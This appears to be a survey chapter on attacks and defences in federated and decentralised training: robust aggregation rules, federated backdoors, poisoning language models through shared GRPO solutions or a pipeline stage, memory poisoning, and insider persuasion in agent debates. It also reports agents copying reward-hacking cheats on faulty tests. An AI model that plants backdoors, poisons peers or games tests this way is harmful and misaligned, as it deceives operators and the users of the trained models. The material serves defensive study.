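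Norm clipping limits each update's norm, its overall length across all the parameters, before averaging. The server shrinks any update longer than a limit *M* to that length. With a limit of 2, the update of 100 becomes 2 and the average is 1.24. One of *m* equally weighted clients can then contribute at most *M*/*m* to the average. The server may also add a little random noise to the result to blur small changes that survive clipping.

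| Rule | Bad clients tolerated, if honest data are alike | Server's work | Result with 100 | Result with 1.2 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | One sum | 20.84 | 1.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | One median per parameter | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, F = 1 | F, if fewer than half | One sort per parameter | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | Fewer than half | Several passes over all updates | 1.1 | 1.1 |
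| Krum, F = 1 | F, if *n* is more than 2F + 2 | Every pair of updates | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Clipping at 2 | No fixed number | One length per update | 1.24 | 1.08 |

Krum requires the most computation. With 100 clients, the server must compare 4,950 pairs of updates, each with perhaps millions of entries. Its guarantee is also narrower than it appears in the table, because the proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that honest updates are accurate. With five clients and one insider, a typical honest update's error must be less than about a quarter of the length of the true update. As training converges, the true update shrinks towards zero and the proof stops applying.

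### The small bias that survives

In the last column of the table, the insider sends 1.2, the same as the highest honest update. Nobody can reject it for being extreme without also rejecting an honest client. The median is still 0.05 above the honest average of 1.05. Krum does worse, returning 1.2 because the two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours. Plain averaging comes closer to the honest average than either the median or Krum.

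An error of 0.05 hardly matters in one round, but if the insider causes the same error for 100 rounds, the parameter can drift by as much as 5. The honest clients' updates will work against the drift once it hurts their own results. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe attacks of this kind as the strongest known when all clients have similar data. Each step is hard to detect, but the errors accumulate until training fails. Those attacks aim to disrupt training, but an insider could also use small repeated errors to move the model towards a particular one they want.

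The rules differ in how much bias they allow. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) bounds a rule's squared error by a coefficient *κ* times the variance of the honest updates, and proves that no rule can have a *κ* below F/(*n* − 2F), where F is the number of insiders among *n* clients. With one insider among 100 clients, that limit is about 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, *κ* is also about 0.01 for the trimmed mean, but about 1 for the median, the geometric median and Krum. The trimmed mean has a lower *κ* than the median because it drops only two values per parameter and averages the other 98, whereas the median uses only the middle one or two.

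Allouah and colleagues improve the weaker rules by mixing the updates first. The server replaces each update with the average of its *n* − F nearest updates, including itself, and then applies the rule. In the example where the insider sends 100, all four honest updates become 1.05, and their median is exactly the honest average. When the insider sends 1.2, mixing gives 1.125, slightly worse than the median alone. Mixing improves the worst case, so it may not help in every round.

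Another way to shrink the bias is to make the honest updates more alike. Part of their spread is noise, because each client computes its update from a random sample of its own data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, have each client send a running average, called its momentum, in place of its latest gradient (the slope of its loss, which it would otherwise send):

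$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t$$

Here *g* is the new gradient and *β* sets how much of the past to keep. With *β* at 0.9, independent noise eventually shrinks by a factor of more than four. If the whole spread from 0.9 to 1.2 were noise, it would narrow to about 0.07, and the insider's bias of 0.05 would fall to about 0.01.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the honest clients' momentums move closer to each other as training proceeds. In their tests on three image datasets, momentum and a robust rule worked best together, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks. But momentum can't remove real differences between clients' data. It also requires clients that take part repeatedly, since a phone that trains once has no past gradients to average.

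### Why a model can converge and still hide a backdoor

The convergence proofs for these rules show that training ends with a model that works well, on average, on the honest clients' data. They don't cover inputs the honest clients don't have. If no honest client has a picture of a car with racing stripes, a model that labels such cars as birds can have the same loss on honest data as a model that doesn't, so a theorem about that loss can't rule out the backdoored one. Karimireddy and colleagues state that they study overall accuracy, and they leave backdoors as an open problem.

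Rules therefore have to be tested to see whether they stop a backdoor, and the early results seemed to conflict. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested limits on the norm of each client's update, using digits handwritten by 3,383 people and selecting 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little noise weakened the attack further.

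*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite result using rarer inputs. In one test, the attacker tried to make a photograph classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard training collection contains no pictures of those planes, so no honest client had any. The server selected 10 of 200 clients per round, and an attacker took part in every tenth round. When the attacker controlled its own training and kept its updates small, clipping, Krum and the geometric median all failed to stop the backdoor. Krum even helped the attacker, because whenever it selected the attacker's update, it discarded all the honest ones.

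An attacker that could only change its training data was less successful. It still got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum blocked it on the photographs. Adding enough noise also stopped the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy for everyone.

The difference between the two studies comes largely from the data the honest clients held. In Sun and colleagues' study, those clients had correctly labelled 7s written by the targeted people, so their training kept correcting the model. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving honest clients some of the plane pictures with correct labels. The backdoor weakened as the honest clients' share of the pictures grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. Clipping therefore works reasonably well against backdoors on inputs that honest clients' data cover, but poorly on rare inputs. It is weaker still against more recent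 attacks such as DOPA.

A general guarantee against backdoors may not be achievable. Wang and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that if tiny changes to an input can fool a network, some modest change to the network's parameters will create a backdoor. Nobody knows how to build large networks that resist such input changes. But the theorem shows only that backdoored parameters exist nearby, and a single client still has to move the shared model to them.

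### Unusual clients look like attackers

Differences between honest clients' data, called heterogeneity, can make a robust rule fail even without an attacker. Suppose 51 honest clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The mean is about 0.01, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1, the same result as if the other 50 clients had sent nothing.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. In the first test, 20 honest clients trained on a collection where some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, 5 of 25 clients were attackers that copied one honest client's updates. Nobody can filter out such a copy by looking at it, because it is identical to an honest update, but it makes one client's data count several times. The last column shows the second test repeated with bucketing, in which the server first averages the updates in random pairs. All figures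 are accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Rule | No attacker, similar data | No attacker, uneven data | Five copiers, uneven data | Same attack, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

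With uneven data and no attacker, models trained with the first three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a guess at the average, did almost as well as the mean throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it, but the user has to choose the limit, and its proof holds only when at most 10% of clients are bad.

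Pairing helps because the average of two updates is more typical than a single update. But one insider spoils a whole pair, so the share of bad inputs can double. Allouah and colleagues argue that random pairing also weakens the worst-case guarantee, so their mixing method is deterministic and uses nearest neighbours.

No aggregation rule can remove the problem completely. A client that sends an unusual update may be malicious or may have valuable data that no other client has, and the server can't tell which from the update alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any method, there are cases where the final error is at least proportional to the share of bad clients times the variance of the honest clients' gradients, however long training runs.

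Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that heterogeneity also lowers the number of attackers a method can tolerate. They describe it with two numbers, *G* and *B*:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2$$

*H* is the set of honest clients, *g* with a subscript is one client's gradient, and *ḡ* is the honest average. *G* covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. *B* describes how quickly the disagreement can grow as the model gets further from it. A method can guarantee a bounded error only if the share of bad clients is below 1/(2 + *B*²), and then the guaranteed error can't be smaller than

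$$\frac{F\,G^2}{8\mu\,\big(n-2F-B^2F\big)}$$

where *μ* measures how sharply the loss curves. When *B* is zero, the limit is the familiar one half. When *B* is 1, it drops to a third.

In the proof, the server receives updates that have two possible explanations. One set of F clients has data that favour a distant model *z*, another set of F clients has data that favour 0, and the remaining clients weakly favour 0. If the first set is honest and the second is lying, the best model is some way from 0 towards *z*. If the first set is lying, the best model is 0, so any model the server returns is wrong in at least one case. The more weakly the remaining clients favour 0, the further away *z* can be, and once the share of bad clients reaches the limit, the error can grow without bound.

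For one insider, the condition becomes *n* > 2 + *B*². In a federation of ten hospitals, a *B*² of 7 makes the smallest error bound that any rule can guarantee eight times as large as when *B* is zero. When *B*² reaches 8, no aggregation rule can guarantee any bound, even though nine of the ten hospitals are honest. These are worst cases, so a particular federation may do much better.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe one way around their own bound. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, every honest gradient is zero at the best model, and robust training can reach that model as long as *B* is small enough. Large neural networks often come close to this, but their spare capacity may leave room for a backdoor.

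Filtering can exclude honest clients whose data look unusual. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest plane pictures, correctly labelled, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, occasionally accepted one, but only when several of these clients took part in the same round.

In another experiment, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker's backdoor out, but it also rejected this client, and the final model was bad at recognising WOW planes. Without Krum, the model learned both the planes and the backdoor. If the unusual client were a hospital that treats a rare disease, the model would work less well for its patients.

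### Filtering updates that the server can't see

Medians, trimmed means and Krum compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server, so an operator has to choose between using these rules and keeping updates private. The geometric median is a partial exception because servers can approximate it by repeatedly computing a weighted average. In principle, they could do this using only masked totals, but each client would have to report its own weight honestly.

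Clipping has a similar weakness. A phone can clip its own update before masking it, but an insider who controls the phone can skip this step. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. In 2019, they described efficient range proofs for this purpose as an open research problem.

Operators could also compromise by masking updates within small random groups. The server would receive only each group's total and could apply a robust rule to the totals, much as it does with pairs. Larger groups protect privacy better, but they also waste more honest updates when an insider spoils the group's total.

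### Certificates and newer filters

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof for a specific input that a limited attack could not have changed the model's answer. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies models against backdoors by clipping the combined model and adding noise to it after each round. When training ends, the server makes many noisy copies of the model and takes their majority answer for each input. If that answer has a clear lead, it would have won even if the attackers had altered their training data by up to a calculated amount. The server needs only the total of the updates, so this method could work with secure aggregation.

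The certificate covers attackers that change their data by a limited amount, all act in the same round, and enlarge their updates by a given factor. It does not cover an insider that sends arbitrary numbers or attacks again in later rounds.

Voting among models trained on separate groups of clients gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds whatever a bad client sends. If an answer leads by at least 2*m* votes, after allowing for how the system breaks ties, *m* bad clients cannot change it. This also holds for rare or triggered inputs, as long as the honest groups would have given the right answer with that lead. If their votes were nearly tied, one insider can change the result.

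Nakada and colleagues tested their voting method, CARVY-FL, in 2026 with 100 clients that each had only two of the ten digits or types of clothing. When the server forms groups at random, some groups lack whole categories and vote less accurately. CARVY-FL uses a short trial update to estimate which clients have similar data, then spreads those clients across different groups. With 50 training digits per client, it certified more than 80% accuracy against up to five bad clients, while random groups did so against up to two. With a single shared model, one bad client reduced the certified accuracy to nearly zero.

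The improved grouping creates a weakness that random grouping doesn't have. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an insider can fake its trial update to influence which group it is placed in. A fake update might also change how the server groups other clients, but the certificate relies on each client affecting only one group. In tests with 10 or 11 attackers spread over 20 groups, backdoors sometimes succeeded more often than with random groups. The trial updates must also be visible to the server, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation at that stage.

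*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch backdoors while rejecting fewer honest clients. In each round, the server finds the layers where clients' updates disagree most in direction, and groups clients by their updates to those layers alone. It then uses each client's record from earlier rounds to remove attackers it missed and reinstate honest clients it wrongly suspected. For clients that remain under suspicion, it replaces the suspect layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result less weight.

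The main tests used 20 clients, including four attackers. The clients had uneven data, and all of them took part in every round. On CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over three attacks, FedSurrogate cut backdoor success from 81.9% to 1.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.7%. It wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of honest clients. FLAME, an older defence that combines clustering, clipping and noise, blocked the backdoors equally well but flagged 32% of honest clients and reduced accuracy to 83.3%.

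Abacha and colleagues also tried three attacks that targeted important layers or imitated honest updates, two of them designed with full knowledge of the defence. None succeeded more than 2.6% of the time, though one raised the share of honest clients flagged on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. With seven attackers among the 20 clients, backdoor success stayed below 2%, but it rose to 15% with eight and 75% with nine.

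These are good results for a federation of organisations, but they don't come with a formal guarantee. The tests used small patches of pixels as triggers, so they don't show how FedSurrogate would handle the rare, natural inputs that got past earlier defences. FedSurrogate also has to inspect individual updates.

### Which rule for which federation

When millions of phones train a model with secure aggregation, the practical choice is to clip each update and add a little noise to the total. The operator should set the clipping limit just above the size of most honest updates and, if possible, require proof that clients stay within it. Any one phone rarely takes part in training, so the remaining risk comes mainly from attackers who control many phones and target a behaviour that honest clients' data don't cover.

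A small group of companies with similar data can use a trimmed mean, with F set to the number of bad members they want to tolerate, and have each member send its momentum. With one insider, this discards only the highest and lowest values for each parameter and leaves the insider little room to shift the result through small, repeated lies. Krum is harder to justify here because it takes more computation and can select the insider's update.

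If the members' data differ a lot, plain medians and Krum are risky even when everyone is honest. Mixing the updates before taking a trimmed mean, or using centred clipping, is a better starting point. The operator should then measure accuracy separately on each member's data, because good overall accuracy can hide the fact that the model no longer works well for one hospital's patients. If only one member has a certain kind of data, no rule can be used to determine from the updates whether that member is honest, so somebody has to check the data or the member by other means.

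Where a backdoor would do serious harm, voting among random groups offers the best guarantee, provided there are enough clients to train several good models. Ten hospitals could form five groups of two. Two insiders could not change the majority prediction if all five models had agreed on it, and one insider could not change it if four had agreed. But each model would learn from only two hospitals and might be too inaccurate to use. In that case, the hospitals could train one model with a filter such as FedSurrogate, but they would have to test it with their own data and with rare inputs that an insider might choose.

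## Language models trained on one another's outputs

Language models can learn together by exchanging text instead of model updates. In decentralised reinforcement learning, each participant, or node, has its model write solutions to problems and shares them with the others. The nodes then score the solutions they collect and train their own models to write more like the best ones. Medians and clipping limits don't help here, because they work on numbers and the nodes exchange written solutions.

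*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) tested training on shared outputs with eight small copies of the open model Qwen2.5. Models that drew half of their training material from the others earned a total reward of 1,093, compared with 562 for models that learned only from their own solutions. At first the researchers also rewarded correct formatting, but they soon dropped this because the right format spread through the group almost immediately without it. The format was useful because the checking program had to read the answers, but an insider wants useless or harmful text to spread the same way.

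### One score for every word

The nodes usually train with a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works on a group of solutions to the same problem. A program gives each solution a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and properly formatted and 0 if not. The method then compares each solution with the rest of its group by computing its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

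Here *r* is the solution's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose one of four solutions gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and the others have about −0.58 each. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the correct solution more likely, with the same weight of +1.73, and the tokens in the other solutions less likely.

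Suppose the problem is the one about gems in a chest, and the correct solution includes a sentence recommending a certain jeweller. The program checks only the answer, 595, so the model learns the recommendation along with the arithmetic. The solution would have earned the same reward, +1.73, without the recommendation, so an operator who watches the rewards has no reason to suspect an attack. Scoring each step of the working would help a little, but such scores still don't assess every word.

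### What one insider taught three models

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this weakness with four nodes, one of them malicious. The models were 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In each iteration, the group trained on 32 problems with 12 solutions each. Some runs used school mathematics problems, and others used problems the model had to solve by writing a program. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and compared it with training in which every node was honest.

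The insider tried four kinds of poisoned solution:

- **An irrelevant phrase.** The insider added "Hail to the Thief" to its reasoning. Within about 40 iterations, the phrase appeared in almost 100% of the honest models' solutions.
- **A false equation.** The insider's solutions stated that 2 and 2 make 5. The honest models' success rate for this equation levelled off at around 90%.
- **An unwanted import.** The insider's programs used an outside code library that an attacker could own. The honest models did the same in over 50% of cases.
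- **Needless length.** The insider submitted the longest correct solution it could find among 80 attempts. The honest models' solutions more than doubled in length, which would make the models more expensive to run.

The false equation is good evidence of redirection because only the answer 5 counted. Honest models sometimes wrote that 2 + 2 = 3, which Blagoev and colleagues scored as a failure. One honest model calculated that two people had taken 2 + 2 = 5 rides at 6 tickets each, for a total of 30 tickets instead of 24. The honest models' accuracy also fell significantly on a separate set of problems that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

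The figure for the import probably understates the danger, because the researchers also counted the attack as a failure when honest models imported the library but never used it, or called functions it didn't contain. Importing a Python library already runs code from it, and its owner could add something harmful after people start using the model. The honest models' rewards also dropped clearly during this attack, so an operator might have noticed that something was wrong, but not what or who had caused it.

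The insider in these tests had the correct answers and worked solutions. In two further tests, it had to guess each answer by solving the problem several times and taking the most common result. The attacks worked just as well. They also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer.

### Who picks the problems

The number of nodes matters less than the share of solutions that the insider writes. One malicious node in four and two in eight both write a quarter of them. If a share *p* of a group is poisoned, and only the poisoned solutions earn a reward, each has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). Their combined effect on the model, relative to the size of the group, is

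$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

This is largest, at 0.5, when half of the group is poisoned, and it is still 0.4 when only a fifth is. It falls to zero if the whole group is poisoned, because the model learns nothing from solutions that all receive the same reward.

In the arrangement Blagoev and colleagues call horizontal, all nodes answer the same problems, so poisoned solutions compete with honest ones. Suppose the insider writes 3 of the 12 solutions in a group. If the nine honest solutions are all wrong, each poisoned solution gets a score of +1.73. If six honest solutions are right, they and the three poisoned ones each get +0.58, and the honest six teach the model to leave out the planted text. The insider therefore has the most influence early in training, before the honest models have learned the task. In the experiments, the horizontal attack failed when the insider's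 share was very low.

In the vertical arrangement, each node chooses its own problems and writes the whole group of solutions for each. The insider can then include deliberate failures to make its poisoned solutions stand out. The false equation required this arrangement, because the insider had to find problems that naturally involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2. It worked almost as well with a lower malicious share. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs only poisoned prompts and has almost no effect on training performance.

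The system that Amico and colleagues built is vertical, and its nodes sample at random from a shared pool, so a node that contributes more solutions has more influence. Each contribution also includes the answer that the sender gives as correct. Unless the recipient checks that answer independently, the sender controls how its own solutions are graded. In a public trial with thousands of nodes, the models sampled from the pool without filtering. Amico and colleagues acknowledge that large groups can't assume trust, and leave better filtering to future work.

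Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on trusted machines, using solutions generated on computers that anyone could contribute. They assigned each computer's problems with a formula based on its address, the training step and its number of submissions, and trusted validators repeated the calculation. They did this to stop people from choosing easy problems, but it also stops an insider from choosing problems that suit its attack. The insider can still plant text when a suitable problem comes up.

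### Checking the text

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first requires all nodes to run the same model. Each node passes an incoming solution through its own copy and checks that every token is among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second defence uses a separate language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, as a judge. It checks each solution for errors and irrelevant or malicious content, and sets the reward to zero if it finds any.

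| Attack | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Stopped | Stopped |
| False equation | Not stopped | Worked until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Unwanted import | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needless length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The token check missed the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely ways to continue "2 + 2 =". The check missed the long solutions because the model had written them. Those solutions were also correct, so the judge had no grounds to reject them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task.

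The judge's early trouble with the false equation is surprising, because it accepted very few of the poisoned solutions. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it can give a rare mistake a large effect. If the judge rejects eleven poisoned solutions in a group of twelve and accepts one, that solution is the only one with a reward and gets an advantage of about +3.32.

The researchers also measured how often different judges accepted poisoned solutions and honest ones, which they took from the mathematics dataset's own answers.

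| Judge | False equation accepted | Phrase accepted | Honest solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, explains first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, explains first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most poisoned solutions overall also rejected a quarter of the good ones. The largest judge was the best at recognising honest work and false equations, but it let through more than a third of the solutions with the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues think larger models focus on the task and pay less attention to unrelated additions. An operator should test a judge on several kinds of planted text before relying on it.

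None of these attackers adapted to the defences. A judge has to read what the insider writes, so the insider could include text designed to make the judge accept the solution. Blagoev and colleagues mention this risk but leave it to future work.

Two less demanding defenses failed even against these attackers. When each model judged incoming solutions itself, it learned to accept everything, because training rewarded it for correct answers but never for rejecting poisoned solutions. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model gave little protection and slowed legitimate learning.

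A judge that reads text may also miss a signal that isn't visible in it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on unrelated output from another model, such as lists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that ordinary data audits would not catch this. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect survives filtering but does not appear when the two models have different base models. A group of identical models may therefore be more exposed than a mixed one. It is unclear how general the effect is, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight method of fine-tuning.

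The judge could also be compromised. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge can pass a hidden preference to the model it scores, even though the model receives none of the judge's writing. They did not detect this transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model or from different data. No single participant should supply the judge for the whole group.

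### Planted text can spread without training

Some groups of language models keep a shared record of past successes and consult it when they face a new problem. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, show that an insider can exploit this record much as it could exploit a reward. Their insider, one of three agents, helps the group answer an early question correctly and adds a false claim about a later one. The system stores the whole discussion as a success, so the agents find the false claim in their record when the later question arrives.

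On questions that the group would otherwise have answered correctly, the insider got the group to give its chosen wrong answer 32.5% of the time on one benchmark and about 79% on two others. When it made the same claim directly during the later discussion, without a planted record, it succeeded 3.6% to 18.1% of the time. The planted record still worked in 22.9% to 60.2% of cases after an honest agent replaced the insider. The insider had to know the later question in advance. A more selective memory system cut the success rates to between 22% and 40%.

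*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that copy cheating from one another. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Vaid put one agent that always cheated into each network of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The planted agent may not account for all of this cheating, because agents also cheated more after seeing honest neighbours fail the test. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

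In one of Vaid's smaller experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating solutions, but the rejected solutions stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A group that rejects a solution should therefore also remove it from view. Models differ a lot in how they respond to seeing a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

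### An insider that holds part of the model

Participants can also train a model that is too large for any one of them by splitting it into stages, each a block of consecutive layers. Each participant runs one stage, passes its numerical results to the next and receives corrections in return. An insider running a middle stage completely controls its own layers but doesn't see the training text or the model's answers.

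Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the insider control of the second. The group was training the model to discuss finance, while the insider wanted it to answer dangerous requests whenever they contained a trigger word. The insider used a copy of the public base model to prepare a change to its own layers in advance, then added it in ten small steps during the group's training.

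With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests, compared with 20% for a model given the same finance training without an attack. The two models had almost the same error on finance text. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the attacked model safety training, it still answered more than 60% of dangerous requests. When the insider instead added the whole change at the start, safety training removed it.

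These results come from one small model and one subject, and the insider knew how the group had divided the layers. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences. The rules for combining federated updates would be of little use here, because each stage does a different job and so the server has nothing to compare any one stage with.

Some systems give several workers a copy of each stage, which makes it possible to compare the workers' signals. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the stages. These machines compare each worker's signals with a running average and ban workers that repeatedly stray from it. In the main tests, with 128 workers and a quarter of them malicious, the method caught at least nine in ten attackers that corrupted the signals passed forward. It caught none of the attackers that randomly flipped signs in the corrections passed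 back, though these did only modest damage.

All of these attacks aimed to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that undetected attackers can do only limited harm to the training result, but their proof, like the convergence proofs for federated rules, doesn't rule out a backdoor. Their method also requires most of the workers at each stage to be honest, but in the test by Ersoy and colleagues, the insider was the only worker at its stage.

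### Repeating the computation

A stronger defence is to repeat a participant's work and check whether the result is the same. This is hard because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Two honest participants can therefore get different results from the same calculation.

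*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this by fixing the order of operations on all hardware. A client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If all of them cheat in the same way, their results match and the cheating goes undetected. Fixing the order added about 60% to the running time of a one-billion-parameter model, and the client also has to pay at least two providers. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second provider, but they require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

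Nodes that share solutions could use the same method if they all run the same model and publish the random seed used for each solution. Any node could then regenerate a solution and reject it if any token differed. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to stop the attacks that got past their token check, but they did not build it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more tolerant version that compares tokens with those of a trusted copy using the same seed and allows for small hardware differences. It could reliably detect a heavily compressed model within 300 tokens, but a planted sentence is a different kind of change and would need its own test.

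The INTELLECT-2 project used a lighter check. Each computer submitted a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state, using a method from *TOPLOC* (2025). A validator could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the computer had written the solution. The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, because text from a smaller model leaves a recognisable pattern. A few planted words would affect these probabilities much less and might go unnoticed. The project expelled any computer whose work failed a check.

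None of these methods suits a group whose members train different models, because nobody else has the copy of a member's model needed to repeat that member's work. Such a group has to rely on judging the text.

The most complete example so far is the model Open-1B. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published its data, code and a fingerprint of every training step, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. No single person could replay the whole run, so many auditors would have to share the work. Training was about five times slower than with standard software. An audit can only show that the developers followed the published recipe, so it would miss harm built into the recipe itself, such as a backdoor in the published data.

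Similar records for a split model could expose an insider like the one Ersoy and colleagues tested. Auditors who replayed a random tenth of the insider's training steps would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of its ten changes. An insider that made the whole change in one step would have only a 10% chance of being caught, but in the experiment, safety training erased a backdoor added that way.

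## Persuasion by one agent in a language-model debate

An insider can redirect a debate by changing the other agents' answers, without changing what any model has learned. It can write to those agents before they vote.

### How one agent turns a majority

Ju and colleagues followed Du and colleagues' procedure and had three honest agents and one insider discuss multiple-choice questions. Each agent first answered alone, with an argument of one to three sentences, and then had two more rounds in which it read the others' messages and could revise its answer. Finally, each honest agent read the last messages and submitted an answer for a majority vote that excluded the insider. The insider therefore had three messages to win over two of the three honest agents.

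In the chest of gems example, all three honest agents first answer 595, and the insider argues for 560. After reading its argument, one honest agent switches. Each of the other two now reads two messages in favour of 560 and one in favour of 595. If one of them also switches, the group's answer is 560. The first agent to switch does much of the persuading for the insider, because it sincerely argues for the wrong answer. In the debate about Python's sum function, the agent that switched to 12 told the others that it agreed with the insider's calculation.

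If the agents had voted without talking, the insider could have added only one wrong answer to three right ones.

### Argument, confidence and numbers

An agent might change its answer because the insider's argument is convincing though false, because the insider sounds confident, or because most of the group seems to agree with it. A single message can combine all three, and the agent's own explanation doesn't reliably show which of them caused the change.

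In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When copies of the open model Qwen3.5-9B changed their answers in a debate, this early answer matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when agents changed their answers after reconsidering alone. So in many debates, an agent had in effect decided before it wrote down its reasons.

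Researchers separate the causes by editing the messages that an agent reads. Batra and colleagues showed some agents only their peers' final answers and others only their peers' reasoning. They measured how much each version raised the ratio of the probability of a peer's answer to that of the agent's own previous answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answers multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 and the reasoning multiplied it by about 3.7. On their logarithmic scale, reasoning accounts for 69% of the two effects combined, compared with 60% for a small Gemma model.

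The bare answers come closest to measuring conformity, since the agent learns only what the others chose. The whole 69% should not be credited to the quality of the arguments, because written reasoning also has a tone and often makes clear which answer it supports. Batra and colleagues did not vary how confident the messages sounded, so their results do not show how much of the 69% is due to confidence.

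In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a single peer present the same wrong answer in four ways. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer writes | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
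| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible false reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. That choice also makes GPT-4o look worse than the other two models, so the useful comparisons are within each column. Plausible false reasoning worked best on all three models. Simply claiming to be correct made no difference to GPT-4o but added 14 points for Qwen3-Plus. The false reasoning was about 100 tokens longer than the general text, so some of its advantage may come from length.

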